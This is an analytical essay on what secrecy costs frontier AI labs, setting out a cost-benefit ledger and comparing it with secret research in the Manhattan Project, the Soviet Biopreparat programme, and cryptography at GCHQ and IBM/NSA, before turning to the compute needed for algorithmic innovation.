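# The cost of secrecy in frontier AI research compared with earlier secret science

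## What does secrecy cost a research organisation?

Research secrecy means keeping findings and methods from people outside the organisation that produced them. Governments have long required it in weapons and code-breaking work, and companies rely on it to protect trade secrets. It now also shapes much of the work at frontier labs, the companies that train some of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models.

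AI companies used to be more open about their research. Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), noted that researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences and posted it online, sometimes with the code. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored thirteen AI companies on how much they disclose. The average was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. Part of that fall may be due to changes in the index's questions and the addition of new companies, but some firms did withdraw information. In 2025, for example, AI21 Labs no longer published the amount of computing used to build its model, as it had in 2024.

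A company that keeps a finding secret hopes to stay ahead of its rivals for a while, but secrecy also hurts the company in several ways. Whether the benefits to the company outweigh the drawbacks depends partly on what it is trying to hide.

### How a frontier model is made

Most current AI models are neural networks, which are made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength called a weight. Training repeatedly adjusts these weights until the model makes fewer mistakes.

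Developers begin with pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, this takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers train the model further on chosen examples, or reward good answers and penalise bad ones. They alternate this training with tests until the model behaves as they want.

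Few developers describe these steps in full, but *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report from the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents six language models along with their data, code and training logs. The largest has about 375 billion parameters, most of them weights. The team pretrained it on 15.1 trillion tokens, then used about 1.9 trillion more carefully selected tokens in a middle stage. For post-training, they trained five specialist versions in areas such as search and tool use, merged them into one model and trained it on a last round of examples. That took 13.3 days of running time.

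Pretraining used most of the compute (processing power), so the team made its main choices beforehand using small experiments. To choose the learning rate, which governs how far each training step moves the weights, the team fitted a rule across models of different sizes. To choose the data mixture, it predicted how a full-size model trained on each mixture would score, rather than relying on the scores of small trial models, and ended up with a mixture heavy in web text. Anyone who learned that result would benefit from the experiments without having to run them.

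The cost of the final training run, which produces the released model, can be a poor guide to the cost of the research behind it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the research organisation RAND by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reported a cost of $5.6 million for the final run of its V3 model. That figure left out earlier research and trial runs. Analysts have put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. The two sums are not directly comparable, because the hardware serves many runs and models, but the difference could cover many experiments that a rival would like to skip.

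### What there is to hide

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define algorithmic insights as the "novel techniques, methods, or design know-how" that materially improve AI systems. They exclude raw data, trained models and knowledge that is already public. Algorithmic insights arise at every stage. In pretraining they include the transformer, the network design behind most current language models, and the discovery of how best to divide a fixed compute budget between a larger model and more data. A well-known post-training insight is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's preferences between answers to make a model more helpful. Other insights make a finished model cheaper to run, such as speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text and a larger one checks it.

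Together, such improvements halved the compute that language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Much of that progress came from published work, so the rate reflects the value of insights in general, not the value of any one lab's secrets.

An insight is harder to guard than a model's weights. The weights of the largest K2-Horizon model are a 758-gigabyte download, and a company can keep such a file on a few guarded servers. An insight may be recorded in code, a design document and a chat message, and also remembered by everyone who worked on it. A company can also release a model's weights without releasing the insights behind it. Many companies offer open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, but *K2-Horizon* notes that they rarely release the data and decisions behind those models.

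Stolen weights give a thief a model that is ready to run. A stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, but only if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it.

How hard an insight is to keep depends, on Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' account, on four properties:

- Size: a tuning trick may fit into a few sentences of conversation, while a complete training pipeline can run to tens of thousands of lines of code.
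- Access: the more staff who need the insight for their work, the more people who can leak it.
- Medium: an idea that exists only in two researchers' memories calls for different precautions from one written into shared software.
- Observability: some training tricks leave no visible trace in the product. The idea of a reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers, was easy for outsiders to notice and copy.

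The insight's value also depends on its transferability and shelf life. Transferability is how easily it carries over to other models, chips or tasks. Shelf life is how long it gives an advantage, which ranges from weeks to years. That advantage can end when somebody leaks the secret, a rival finds the same thing independently or a better method replaces it.

The RAND team saw no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how much information it takes to convey. Participants in the team's workshop said the attention mechanism, which is central to the transformer, is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call. The finding rests on the judgement of some twenty experts rather than on a count of actual leaks, but it fits the examples. A lab that wants to protect its best ideas probably has to restrict how its people talk and work, as well as where it stores its files.

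### A ledger for the secret-holder

Four quantities are enough to set out the holder's position.

- L stands for lost outside contributions: the ideas, criticism, corrections and tools that outsiders would have supplied if they had known about the work.
- F stands for internal friction. It includes the duplicated effort and slow decisions that follow when a lab practises compartmentalisation, which means dividing itself so that each person sees only what their own job requires.
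- P stands for protection and hiring: guards, vetting and isolated computers, and also the higher pay or weaker candidates that a lab accepts because its researchers cannot publish.
- E stands for the exclusion benefit, the gain from rivals' not having the finding. It is roughly the monthly value of the lead multiplied by the number of months the secret lasts.

Secrecy is a net benefit to the holder when E is greater than L + F + P. Isolation cost is the sum of L, F and the hiring part of P.

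P varies enormously with the opponent a lab is guarding against, from ordinary good practice against casual hackers to isolated sites with living quarters against the most capable states. P also includes the effect of secrecy on hiring, which is easy to overlook. Bostrom observes that researchers like to work where they can publish, because publication shows their ability to peers and future employers. He thinks this motive is probably strongest among the most capable young researchers, the people a frontier lab most wants, because they have the most to gain from showing what they can do.

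E also needs correcting, because strictly it should count only the months of lead that secrecy adds. Even a lab that publishes at once has a short lead, since rivals take time to understand and copy a new idea.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a lab discovers a cheaper way to train models, and each extra month of exclusive use is worth $10 million. Secrecy costs the lab $30 million at the start for security and recruitment, then $3 million a month in lost outside help and $2 million a month in friction. The lab therefore gains a net $5 million a month and recovers the initial $30 million after six months.

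| Case (millions of dollars) | E | L | F | P | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret lasts 12 months | 120 | 36 | 24 | 30 | +30 |
| Rival finds the method after 4 months | 40 | 12 | 8 | 30 | −10 |
| Secret lasts 12 months, but outside help would have been worth 6 a month | 120 | 72 | 24 | 30 | −6 |

Secrecy becomes a net loss in the second case because the secret is short-lived, and in the third because outsiders had more to offer. If secrecy did more harm each month than the lead was worth, it would be a net loss however long the secret lasted.

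In practice, these entries are hard to assign to a single secret, because a lab spreads the cost of guards and vetting over many secrets, and friction also slows work that nobody needed to hide. Some entries are also easier for managers to see than others. Managers can at least estimate the sales that a lead brings in, and security appears in the budget, but there is no record of a suggestion that an outsider never made. A lab that relies on what it can count will therefore tend to set L too low.

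All of these costs fall on the organisation that keeps the secret, and the costs to society are different. When rivals spend months repeating experiments that a lab has already done, society wastes the effort, but the lab benefits, because slowing rivals is the purpose of its secrecy. Bostrom mostly considers the effects on society, and he treats openness by a single lab separately from a rule that binds everyone. This section covers the organisation's own costs, so it counts harm to others only where it also affects the organisation, for example if a field with too few published results produces fewer ideas for the lab to borrow.

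### Using what outsiders know

A lab that publishes nothing can still read what everyone else publishes. How much it learns from that reading depends on its absorptive capacity, which Cohen and Levinthal (1990) define as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and put it to commercial use. This ability comes mainly from already knowing a good deal about the subject, so research spending helps a firm understand other people's findings as well as produce its own.

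On this theory, a large secret lab is in a fairly strong position. Its own research keeps it able to follow the public literature, so L may consist mostly of the responses outsiders would have made to its hidden work. Smaller firms that do little research may get much less from the same papers.

However, some of the precautions that protect secrets can weaken this ability. Cohen and Levinthal stress that outside knowledge has to pass between units within a firm before anyone can use it. Compartments obstruct this. They also consider firms that rely on a few "gatekeepers" to follow outside research and explain it to colleagues. This works badly when a field changes fast and unpredictably, because nobody knows in advance which team will need which findings, so it is better to expose many people in the firm to outside work. AI research looks like a field of this kind. A lab that sends only a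 few trusted staff to conferences would reduce P but increase L.

A group that shares one specialised language communicates well internally but may, over time, become unreceptive to outside ideas, the familiar "not invented here" syndrome. In the extreme case, which Cohen and Levinthal call lockout, a firm stops investing in some area of a fast-moving field and loses the knowledge it would need to notice that the area has become important. Hiring helps only in part, because new staff bring outside ideas but need time to pick up the firm's tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by working together and seldom write down. Cohen and Levinthal were writing about innovation in general, not secrecy, so applying their theory to a closed AI lab is an inference, though a natural one.

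### Do the costs grow with time?

The example above treats L and F as constant from month to month, but the physicist and engineer Arthur Kantrowitz (1989) argued that they rise. His essay "The Weapon of Openness" is about military technology in a long peacetime rivalry, but the mechanism he describes could operate in any secret organisation.

Kantrowitz, following the philosopher Karl Popper, held that science advances by trying out new ideas and eliminating errors. Secrecy hampers both. Someone with an unwelcome idea usually has to win support outside the hierarchy first, and in a secret project there is almost nobody outside to persuade. Kantrowitz distinguished ordinary errors, which people can correct without embarrassing anyone important, from "cherished" ones, which powerful people protect for the sake of prestige, politics or money. In open science, critics attack a cherished error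 at meetings and in journals, but in a secret project the dispute becomes an internal political fight, which the stronger side wins whatever the technical merits. He expected the damage to be greatest in projects that attempt a large advance, since these run into the most errors.

Kantrowitz argued that secrecy could be a good tactic in an emergency but a bad permanent policy, because an organisation's habits get worse the longer it works in secret. Staff see colleagues use secrecy to hide failures or to win contests with other departments, see that nothing happens to them, and begin to do the same. "Corruption is a progressive disease", he wrote. A new organisation whose members come from open science starts with better habits, so for a while it can enjoy the advantages of secrecy without the decay. He used this to explain the success of the scientific bodies that the United States set up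 at the start of the Second World War.

The essay is brief and offers few cases, and Kantrowitz admitted that researchers, himself included, start with a strong bias towards openness. His most interesting evidence concerns the National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-breaking service. Its former director Bobby Inman had objected to open research in cryptography, partly because it might show other countries that their codes were weak. Kantrowitz inferred that the NSA expected a handful of academics to find things that the best secret programmes abroad would miss, and he asked why academics should not also find things that the NSA would miss. The argument is clever, but the NSA may simply have thought itself much better than its foreign counterparts, in which case its worry is weak evidence about secret work in general.

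The main reply to Kantrowitz is that long-lived secret organisations have not clearly decayed. The NSA and the large defence contractors have done secret technical work for decades, and it is hard to point to a steady decline between, for example, the 1950s and the 1980s. Commercial firms also routinely develop products in secret without decaying. Kantrowitz has a partial answer about firms, since he was suspicious of operations that escape both public scrutiny and the market, and a company with a bad product eventually hears about it from its customers.

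Neither side can settle from the outside whether the damage from secrecy accumulates. Growing budgets may have hidden a decline at the agencies, secrecy would conceal their failures, and nobody knows how well a more open NSA would have done. Still, the burden of proof seems to lie with those who claim that it does. The lost criticism and protected errors that Kantrowitz describes could do harm at a steady rate, and a sufficiently valuable secret can outweigh steady harm year after year. If the harm does grow, a policy that was well worth it for a lab's first secret may do more harm than good by its tenth.

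## What did secrecy cost in nuclear, biological and cryptographic research?

During the twentieth century, governments did much of their research on nuclear weapons, biological weapons and codes in secret. Enough records and memoirs are now public to make a rough assessment of secrecy's harms and benefits in each field, using the same five questions. The first is what share of the world's experts worked inside the secret organisation, because if nearly all of them did, few outsiders remained whose help it could lose. The second is what was scarce besides ideas, because a rival who learns a secret but lacks the materials to use it gains little. The third is how quickly tests exposed mistakes, because fast tests can catch some of the errors that outside critics would otherwise find. The fourth is how long the secret lasted. The fifth is how much harm historians can trace to secrecy itself,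 rather than to war, bad management or a hard problem.

### The Manhattan Project

The American atomic bomb project is the usual example of secret research that succeeded. General Leslie Groves took charge of it in September 1942, and his scientists tested the first bomb on 16 July 1945. In his memoir *Now It Can Be Told* (1962), Groves called compartmentalisation "the very heart of security". At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where plants separated out the rare fissile form of uranium, tens of thousands of people worked without knowing what they were making.

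Compartmentalisation was looser at Los Alamos, New Mexico, where physicists designed the bomb. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory, set up a weekly colloquium where scientific staff could discuss the problems of the whole laboratory. Groves disliked it but let it continue, so staff could share information fairly freely inside a site that was tightly closed to outsiders.

That arrangement probably helped in 1944. The laboratory had planned a plutonium bomb that worked like a gun, firing one piece of metal into another. In the spring Emilio Segrè's group tested the first plutonium from a reactor and found that its atoms split spontaneously far more often than those in earlier samples. A gun would have been too slow, and the bomb would have blown itself apart before most of the plutonium reacted. In July Oppenheimer abandoned the plutonium gun, and within weeks he reorganised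 the laboratory around implosion, which squeezes the plutonium with explosives. A more divided laboratory might have made the same change, but probably more slowly.

Secrecy endangered workers at the Oak Ridge uranium plant, at least in Richard Feynman's telling. According to his 1975 talk "Los Alamos from Below", the army officers there knew roughly how much purified uranium a bomb needed, and thought they were safe as long as they never had that much in one place. Nobody had told them that water slows neutrons down, so a much smaller amount in solution can start a chain reaction. Emilio Segrè visited, saw workers wheeling containers of uranium solution about, and raised the alarm. Oppenheimer then sent Feynman to tell the officers that Los Alamos could not take responsibility for the plant's safety unless the people there knew how the material behaved. The officers agreed within minutes,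 and engineers redesigned the plant. Feynman polished his stories, but this one describes an unusually clear case of internal friction, in which compartmentalisation kept knowledge the project already had from the people in danger.

Secrecy also did harm that is harder to measure. The physicist Edward Condon, Oppenheimer's deputy, resigned after about six weeks in 1943 and gave the security rules as his main reason. Leo Szilard, who had first conceived of a nuclear chain reaction, told Congress after the war that compartmentalisation had delayed the bomb by more than a year. He thought people in different compartments each had part of the evidence that the project could produce enough fissile uranium, but nobody put the parts together. Szilard and Groves detested each other, so his estimate is a partisan one, though he had watched the early work closely.

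The Manhattan Project lost less outside help to secrecy than a peacetime laboratory would have, because so many of the people who could have helped were already working on it. Los Alamos employed refugees from Germany, Italy and Hungary, and a British team began arriving in late 1943. When Oppenheimer wanted a second opinion on a calculation, the best person to check it often worked at Los Alamos too. Most of the nuclear physicists outside the project were doing other war work or lived in enemy or Soviet territory.

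### What nuclear secrecy bought

Secrecy may have been most useful before the Manhattan Project began. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. In the spring of 1940, Enrico Fermi and his colleagues at Columbia University found that pure graphite absorbed few enough neutrons to be promising. Leo Szilard pressed Fermi not to publish the measurement. Fermi thought the request was absurd but gave in.

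In Heidelberg in early 1941, Walther Bothe measured German graphite and found that it absorbed too many neutrons. The likely reason was impurities. The German project settled on heavy water, which came almost entirely from one plant in Norway that Allied saboteurs and bombers later attacked. The project never achieved a chain reaction.

A published American figure might have shown Bothe that something was wrong with his sample. Withholding it probably removed a chance for the Germans to reconsider but did not by itself decide the matter, although the story is often told as if one withheld measurement crippled a rival. According to the historian Mark Walker, another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, identified the impurities in 1941, and German army officials judged sufficiently pure graphite too expensive while Norwegian heavy water was available.

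Stopping publication could also reveal that secret research was under way. In early 1942 Georgii Flerov, a Soviet physicist who had helped discover the spontaneous splitting of uranium in 1940, was serving in the air force at Voronezh. He went to the university library to see how foreign scientists had responded to the discovery. He found no response, and noticed that the leading American nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission. From the journals alone, he concluded that the Americans must be working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to say so. Soviet spies had obtained a British report on the subject in 1941, so Flerov was confirming something that Soviet intelligence already knew.

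Spies then took most of the technical secrets. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, both physicists at Los Alamos, separately gave the Soviet Union the implosion design, and having two versions reassured Soviet officials that it was not a deception. In all, Soviet agents passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material. The free exchange of information within Los Alamos helped the bomb designers, but it also helped Fuchs and Hall. Groves himself revealed a good deal in August 1945, when he released the Smyth Report, an official account of the project that left out the details he considered most sensitive. Soviet engineers learned from it which methods of producing fissile material had worked, and the historian Michael Gordin judged that Groves's critics were mostly right to call that a valuable gift.

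The Soviet Union tested its first bomb, a copy of the American plutonium design, on 29 August 1949, four years after the first American test. David Holloway estimated in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that espionage saved the Soviet Union one to two years. In 1951 Soviet scientists tested a lighter and more powerful bomb of their own design, which suggests that they could soon have built a bomb without the American design.

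The saving from espionage was no larger because a bomb design is useless without plutonium or enriched uranium. Producing these materials took about four-fifths of the Manhattan Project's spending. The Soviet Union had to find uranium ore, build reactors and run them long enough to make a bomb's worth of plutonium. Stolen papers could shorten that work but not replace it. The Americans and British had also tried to buy up the world's best uranium ore. Espionage partly defeated that plan, because the Soviet Union could use its poorer ore to make plutonium, and the stolen design was for a plutonium bomb.

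### Biopreparat

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons. Soon afterwards it set up Biopreparat, nominally a civilian biotechnology organisation, which secretly ran much of the Soviet biological weapons programme's research. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, so Biopreparat had no American programme to stay ahead of. Secrecy served mostly to hide the programme's existence, and did so for about fifteen years, until Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

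Much of what is known about how secrecy affected the science comes from Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a political scientist who interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists. In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) argued that information and expertise do not guarantee success, which also depends heavily on how a programme organises and manages its people. She developed the argument in a 2014 book of the same name, which four scholars reviewed in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016).

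Tacit knowledge matters a great deal in biology because living organisms respond to small differences in handling and surroundings. In the Hear This Idea interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley explains that passing on this knowledge takes months, and that skill with one organism transfers poorly to another. A programme therefore has to bring people who have solved a problem together with those who have just encountered it.

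Because the Soviet programme was compartmentalised, a scientist who was stuck might not know who else worked on it, let alone who had dealt with the same difficulty. Managers also hid the purpose of the work from some of the people doing it. These barriers made outsiders less likely to discover the programme, but they also made it more likely that one institute would spend months relearning what another already knew.

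The history of Vector, a Biopreparat institute near Novosibirsk, suggests that weapons expertise can take years to pass from one institution to another, even with direct training. When Vector opened in the 1970s, its recruits included leading virologists, and experienced weapons scientists came from an older Soviet facility to train them. The recruits still took about five years to build up the specialised expertise. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks they would have needed much longer without the trainers.

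Secrecy also affected hiring. Leaders of a covert programme want people who will not defect or talk, and such people are not always the best scientists. In Iraq the government replaced competent researchers with party loyalists, and in South Africa a dentist with no background in the subject ran one of the facilities because the head of the programme trusted him. Eden and colleagues report from the book that in the Soviet Union secrecy, together with rigid planning, shortages and political interference, led staff to concentrate on following procedure and sometimes to fake results. This resembles the decay Kantrowitz predicted, although planners and party officials also produced many faked results in Soviet industries that were not secret.

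In secret biological research, tests were a poor substitute for advice from colleagues. A physicist can often find an error in a bomb calculation by measuring a well-defined quantity, but a biological experiment can fail because of the water, the season or the way someone handles the materials, and the researcher may not be able to tell which. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes a Belgian researcher in ordinary open science who spent about a year learning a laboratory technique in New York and then could not reproduce it at home. Such a problem is even harder to solve for a scientist who is not allowed to call another institute.

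The same example also weakens the case against secrecy, because it implies that biology is slow anyway. The American programme, which was secret but did not have to hide its existence from treaty partners, also disappointed its sponsors. Its scientists told Ben Ouagrham-Gormley that they needed about two decades to feel they understood their material well enough. They had colleagues from leading universities, but the programme was often reorganised, poorly coordinated and given low political priority. Historians cannot separate the effect of secrecy from the effects of other factors in either programme.

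Jacques Hymans, one of the book's reviewers, asks how the Soviet programme achieved anything if its structure was as bad as the book claims. According to a defector, it produced hundreds of tons of anthrax bacteria. Hymans suggests that the programme's size and fragmentation may have helped, since its scientists could escape Moscow's attention, while those in Iraq's small programme could not escape Saddam Hussein's. He also complains that the book never defines success, so readers cannot tell how far short the Soviet Union fell. Both points are fair. The interviews give good reason to think that compartments slowed the work, but nobody has shown by how much, and some of them may have protected researchers from more damaging interference from Moscow.

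### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, discovered what is now called public-key cryptography in the early 1970s and told only its allies. James Ellis, who worked there, observed in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that most scientists realise the value of their work by publishing it, whereas cryptographers get the most from theirs by telling possible opponents as little as they can.

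Until then, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages had to share a secret key beforehand. Armed forces had to deliver keys by hand, guard them and destroy them, and the cost grew as they issued more radios. Ellis, like everyone else, assumed this was unavoidable until he came across a 1944 Bell Telephone report describing a telephone system in which the receiver adds noise to the line and then subtracts it, so that only the receiver can hear the speaker. Ellis saw that if the recipient took part in the encryption, the two sides might not need to share a key in advance. In January 1970 he proved that such a system was possible in principle, using hypothetical look-up tables far too large to build.

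Turning the proof into a usable method took almost four years. Ellis admitted that his number theory was weak, and some colleagues thought the idea crazy. In 1973 Clifford Cocks arrived, having decided not to finish a doctorate in number theory. He recalled in Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks* that a mentor described the problem to him and that he had the outline of a solution that night. He thought it helped that he did not know how many people had already failed.

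In Cocks's method, set out in a report dated 20 November 1973, the recipient chooses two large prime numbers, P and Q, keeps them private and sends out their product, N. The sender turns the message into a number M, raises it to the power N and sends the remainder after division by N. Anyone who knows P and Q can easily recover M, but an eavesdropper who has only N must first find its factors, which is extremely hard if the primes are large enough.

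His colleague Malcolm Williamson proposed another method in January 1974 and later a simpler one, which lets two people agree on a secret key by exchanging messages in public. Both start from a publicly known base x and modulus q. One person picks a secret number a and sends the remainder when x<sup>a</sup> is divided by q. The other picks b and sends the remainder for x<sup>b</sup>. Each then raises the number received to their own secret power and takes the remainder again, so both get the remainder for x<sup>ab</sup>, which is the key. With x = 2, q = 11, a = 3 and b = 4, they send 8 and 5, and both get 4. With very large numbers, an eavesdropper who sees both messages cannot feasibly work out the key.

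Researchers who asked the right question could discover these ideas without special materials such as plutonium, and academics soon did. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman presented the general concept in June 1976 and published the same key-exchange method as Williamson's in November. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman described RSA, of which Cocks's scheme is a special case, in April 1977. Ellis's concept had stayed secret for a little over six years and Cocks's method for less than three and a half.

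GCHQ also misjudged how close the academics were to a working method. According to Bomgardner's *Non-Secret Encryption*, an article from the NSA's history centre, Ellis wrote in July 1976 that Diffie and Hellman had little idea how to make their concept work, but they found a way a month later.

The two timelines give a rough measure of how much a larger research community sped up the work. GCHQ took 46 months to get from Ellis's proof to Cocks's method, while researchers working in public took ten months to get from Diffie and Hellman's first presentation to RSA. The comparison somewhat understates how long the academics took, because Diffie had been thinking about the problem for some time before he presented anything, and a single comparison proves little. But GCHQ's delay ended when one number theorist heard the question, and universities had many number theorists.

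GCHQ gained little from the years it was ahead. It considered using Cocks's method but decided that the special hardware would be slow and too expensive, which Cocks thinks was correct at the time. The main benefit was that companies and foreign governments went without the technique for longer. The NSA certainly valued that delay. In 1979 its mathematician Robert Kibler worried that public-key methods would make commercial products more secure and, more seriously, that the rest of the world was learning ideas the agencies had thought were theirs alone.

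Outsiders also found things that GCHQ had not. Ellis acknowledged that his colleagues had not anticipated the public schemes based on the knapsack problem, a puzzle about which numbers in a list add up to a given total. Those schemes turned out to be weak. A more important omission, according to Schneier on Security's *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, was digital signatures, which let anyone check who sent a message. Military users had not needed them as commercial ones did. Schneier also says that GCHQ failed to see that public-key methods could solve the problem of distributing keys. Cocks, who took part in the work, contradicts him in G-Research's *Cliff Cocks on the origins of public key cryptography* (2024), saying that Ellis took up the question because the cost of managing keys was rising.

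GCHQ could read published academic papers like anyone else, but it did not always keep up. Cocks learned that others had rediscovered his method when he read a copy of *Scientific American* at lunch. He concluded that his staff could not follow all the relevant theory, so as chief mathematician he funded university research posts and later set up the Heilbronn Institute in Bristol, where academics spend half their time on problems from GCHQ. The institute's budget is one cost of GCHQ's isolation. However, Cocks found GCHQ more collaborative than a university, because people there would present half-finished ideas without worrying about who got the credit.

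GCHQ kept its priority secret until 1997, two decades after the methods themselves had become public.

### Differential cryptanalysis

A second cryptographic secret lasted much longer. Around 1974 a team at IBM, with advice from the NSA, designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the American government adopted in 1977. The cipher was public, but the reasons for its design stayed secret until Coppersmith (1994) explained them in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*. Coppersmith had been on the IBM team and knew at the time of a powerful way to break ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis.

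DES scrambles each block of a message in sixteen rounds. Each round combines part of the block with bits of the secret key using XOR, which gives 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they match. The result then goes through fixed look-up tables called S-boxes. An attacker who does not know the key soon can't work out how a single message changes, so the attack uses two messages with a known difference. Both are combined with the same key bits, which cancel out when the attacker XORs the results, because (a XOR k) XOR (b XOR k) equals a XOR b. The attacker therefore knows the difference between the inputs to the first S-boxes without knowing the key.

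An S-box produces some output differences more often than others. For one input difference in the first S-box of DES, one output difference occurs in 8 of the 32 possible pairs, where an even spread would give 2. The attacker can deduce bits of the key by following the most likely differences from round to round over many pairs.

IBM's designers set the maximum at 8 in 32, so each S-box produces the expected difference at most a quarter of the time. They also arranged the wiring so that any attack would involve many S-boxes, about nineteen over twelve rounds. If the S-boxes behave independently, the chance that all nineteen produce the expected differences is at most one in 4<sup>19</sup>, or about one in 275 billion.

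Coppersmith says that after talks with the NSA the team kept quiet, because the method worked against many ciphers and publishing it would have reduced an American advantage over other countries. Academics rediscovered the method about sixteen years later. Bert den Boer used some of the ideas in 1988 against FEAL, a Japanese cipher. Biham and Shamir (1990), in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, described the general method and broke an eight-round version of DES in minutes on a personal computer. Their attack on the full sixteen rounds, in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* (1993), was impractical because it needed about 2<sup>47</sup> (140 trillion) messages chosen by the attacker. Biham and Shamir also found that almost any change to the structure of DES made it much weaker. Coppersmith told them only after their rediscovery that his team had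 known about the method.

This secret lasted about five times as long as Cocks's, partly because few people outside governments studied ciphers professionally in the mid-1970s and public researchers had few modern ciphers to practise on. Companies and academics published new designs in the 1980s, and Biham and Shamir credit one of these, FEAL, with prompting the first version of their attack. Public-key cryptography, by contrast, solved a problem that people already faced as computer networks spread. In both cases, how long the secret lasted depended on the size of the outside community and on whether anyone in it had a reason to look.

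The secret was probably very useful to the NSA, since the method also worked against versions of several other ciphers that their designers had believed strong. Secrecy did more harm to IBM. Because the company would not explain its S-boxes, many people suspected that it had hidden a trap door in them, and Coppersmith was still trying to dispel the suspicion in 1994. He was defending his own work, but Biham and Shamir's results support him on this point.

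Anyone can check a proposed attack on a cipher by running it, often within a day, but no test can show that a cipher is safe from attacks that nobody has thought of. Confidence in a cipher therefore comes mainly from the number of capable people who have tried and failed to break it, which makes outside critics hard to replace. In 1993 Mitsuru Matsui published linear cryptanalysis, which broke DES with fewer messages than the differential attack. The DES S-boxes were not well suited to resist it, and the designers had apparently missed it. This gives some support to Kantrowitz's suspicion that academics could find things the NSA would not.

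| | Manhattan Project | Biopreparat | GCHQ and IBM/NSA cryptography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of talent inside | Very high for nuclear physics | High within the Soviet Union, but cut off from world biology | High among code specialists; most mathematicians were outside |
| Scarce besides ideas | Plutonium, enriched uranium, industrial plant | Tacit skill | Very little |
| Speed of tests | Fast for measurements; full test only at the end | Slow and hard to interpret | Fast for attacks; no test proves safety |
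| How long the secret lasted | About 4 years for the bomb, with espionage | About 15 years for the programme's existence | About 3½ years for Cocks's method; about 16 for differential cryptanalysis |
| Traceable cost | Danger at Oak Ridge; a disputed delay of over a year | Lost exchange of skills, amount unknown | Slow progress after Ellis's proof; missed ideas; suspicion of DES |

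## Does dependence on computing power make secrecy cheaper?

Frontier AI research falls between the atomic bomb, which required scarce materials as well as a design, and public-key cryptography, which required little besides ideas. A researcher can think of a better way to train a model without much computing power, but testing it on a large model may take thousands of expensive chips.

Dependence on compute has two opposing effects. Outsiders who cannot afford the experiments have less to offer a lab, so the lab loses less (L) by shutting them out. But when experiments are expensive, a leaked result can save a rival a lot of money. That makes secrecy more valuable while it lasts, but it also gives rivals more reason to steal or copy, so the lab has to spend more on protection (P) and has more to lose if the protection fails.

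### What outsiders can do with little compute

University researchers usually have very little computing power. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which the typical academic AI researcher could use about four graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most AI calculations) at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Companies produced nearly 90% of that year's notable AI models, and universities produced none.

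However, a researcher can improve frontier models without building one. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, studied 36 pretraining techniques that the developers of two strong open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, used. For each technique, he added up the compute behind every model in the paper that introduced it and noted how fast the hardware was. About half of the techniques took no more compute than OpenAI needed to train GPT-2, its 2019 language model. About half also needed no more hardware than eight H100s, a type of Nvidia GPU that many AI companies use. *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer, used one machine with eight older GPUs.

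Nine of the 36 took almost no training compute. Many of these were faster ways of doing the same calculation, so the inventors did not have to train a whole model to check them. Some still needed a lot of hardware. For example, ZeRO, a way of dividing a model's memory among many chips, needed the equivalent of about fifty H100s.

Barnett found that, excluding techniques that took almost no compute, the total compute used to develop a new technique grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year, and the capacity of the hardware used grew by a factor of about 2.1. A dollar buys about 1.3 times as much capacity each year, so the hardware for a new technique gets roughly two-thirds more expensive every year. If the trend continues, developing the median technique of 2028 will take about 1,000 H100s.

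These figures probably understate the compute needed to develop a technique that is useful to a frontier lab. Barnett counted only published experiments and the first demonstration of each technique, which leaves out failed experiments and the later work that showed the technique still helped in large models. He also had no data on techniques that closed labs have kept secret. On the other hand, researchers with plenty of compute had little reason to economise, so some could probably have used less.

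Outsiders may also be able to learn more from small experiments than many researchers believed. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) investigated why small models had often been a bad guide to large ones. They trained models of 4 million to 268 million parameters and found that the small ones are very sensitive to hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate that researchers choose before training. The team could not find a reliable rule linking model size and data to performance when it tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, but it found an accurate one with 256. The smallest models train in under an hour on one GPU, so 256 runs at that size would cost less than $800 if a GPU rents for $3 an hour.

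The team then used small models to work out where in a transformer to put the normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside the network within a steady range. The field had taken years to settle that question. But small errors grow when researchers extrapolate to much larger models, and choosing training data probably requires different methods.

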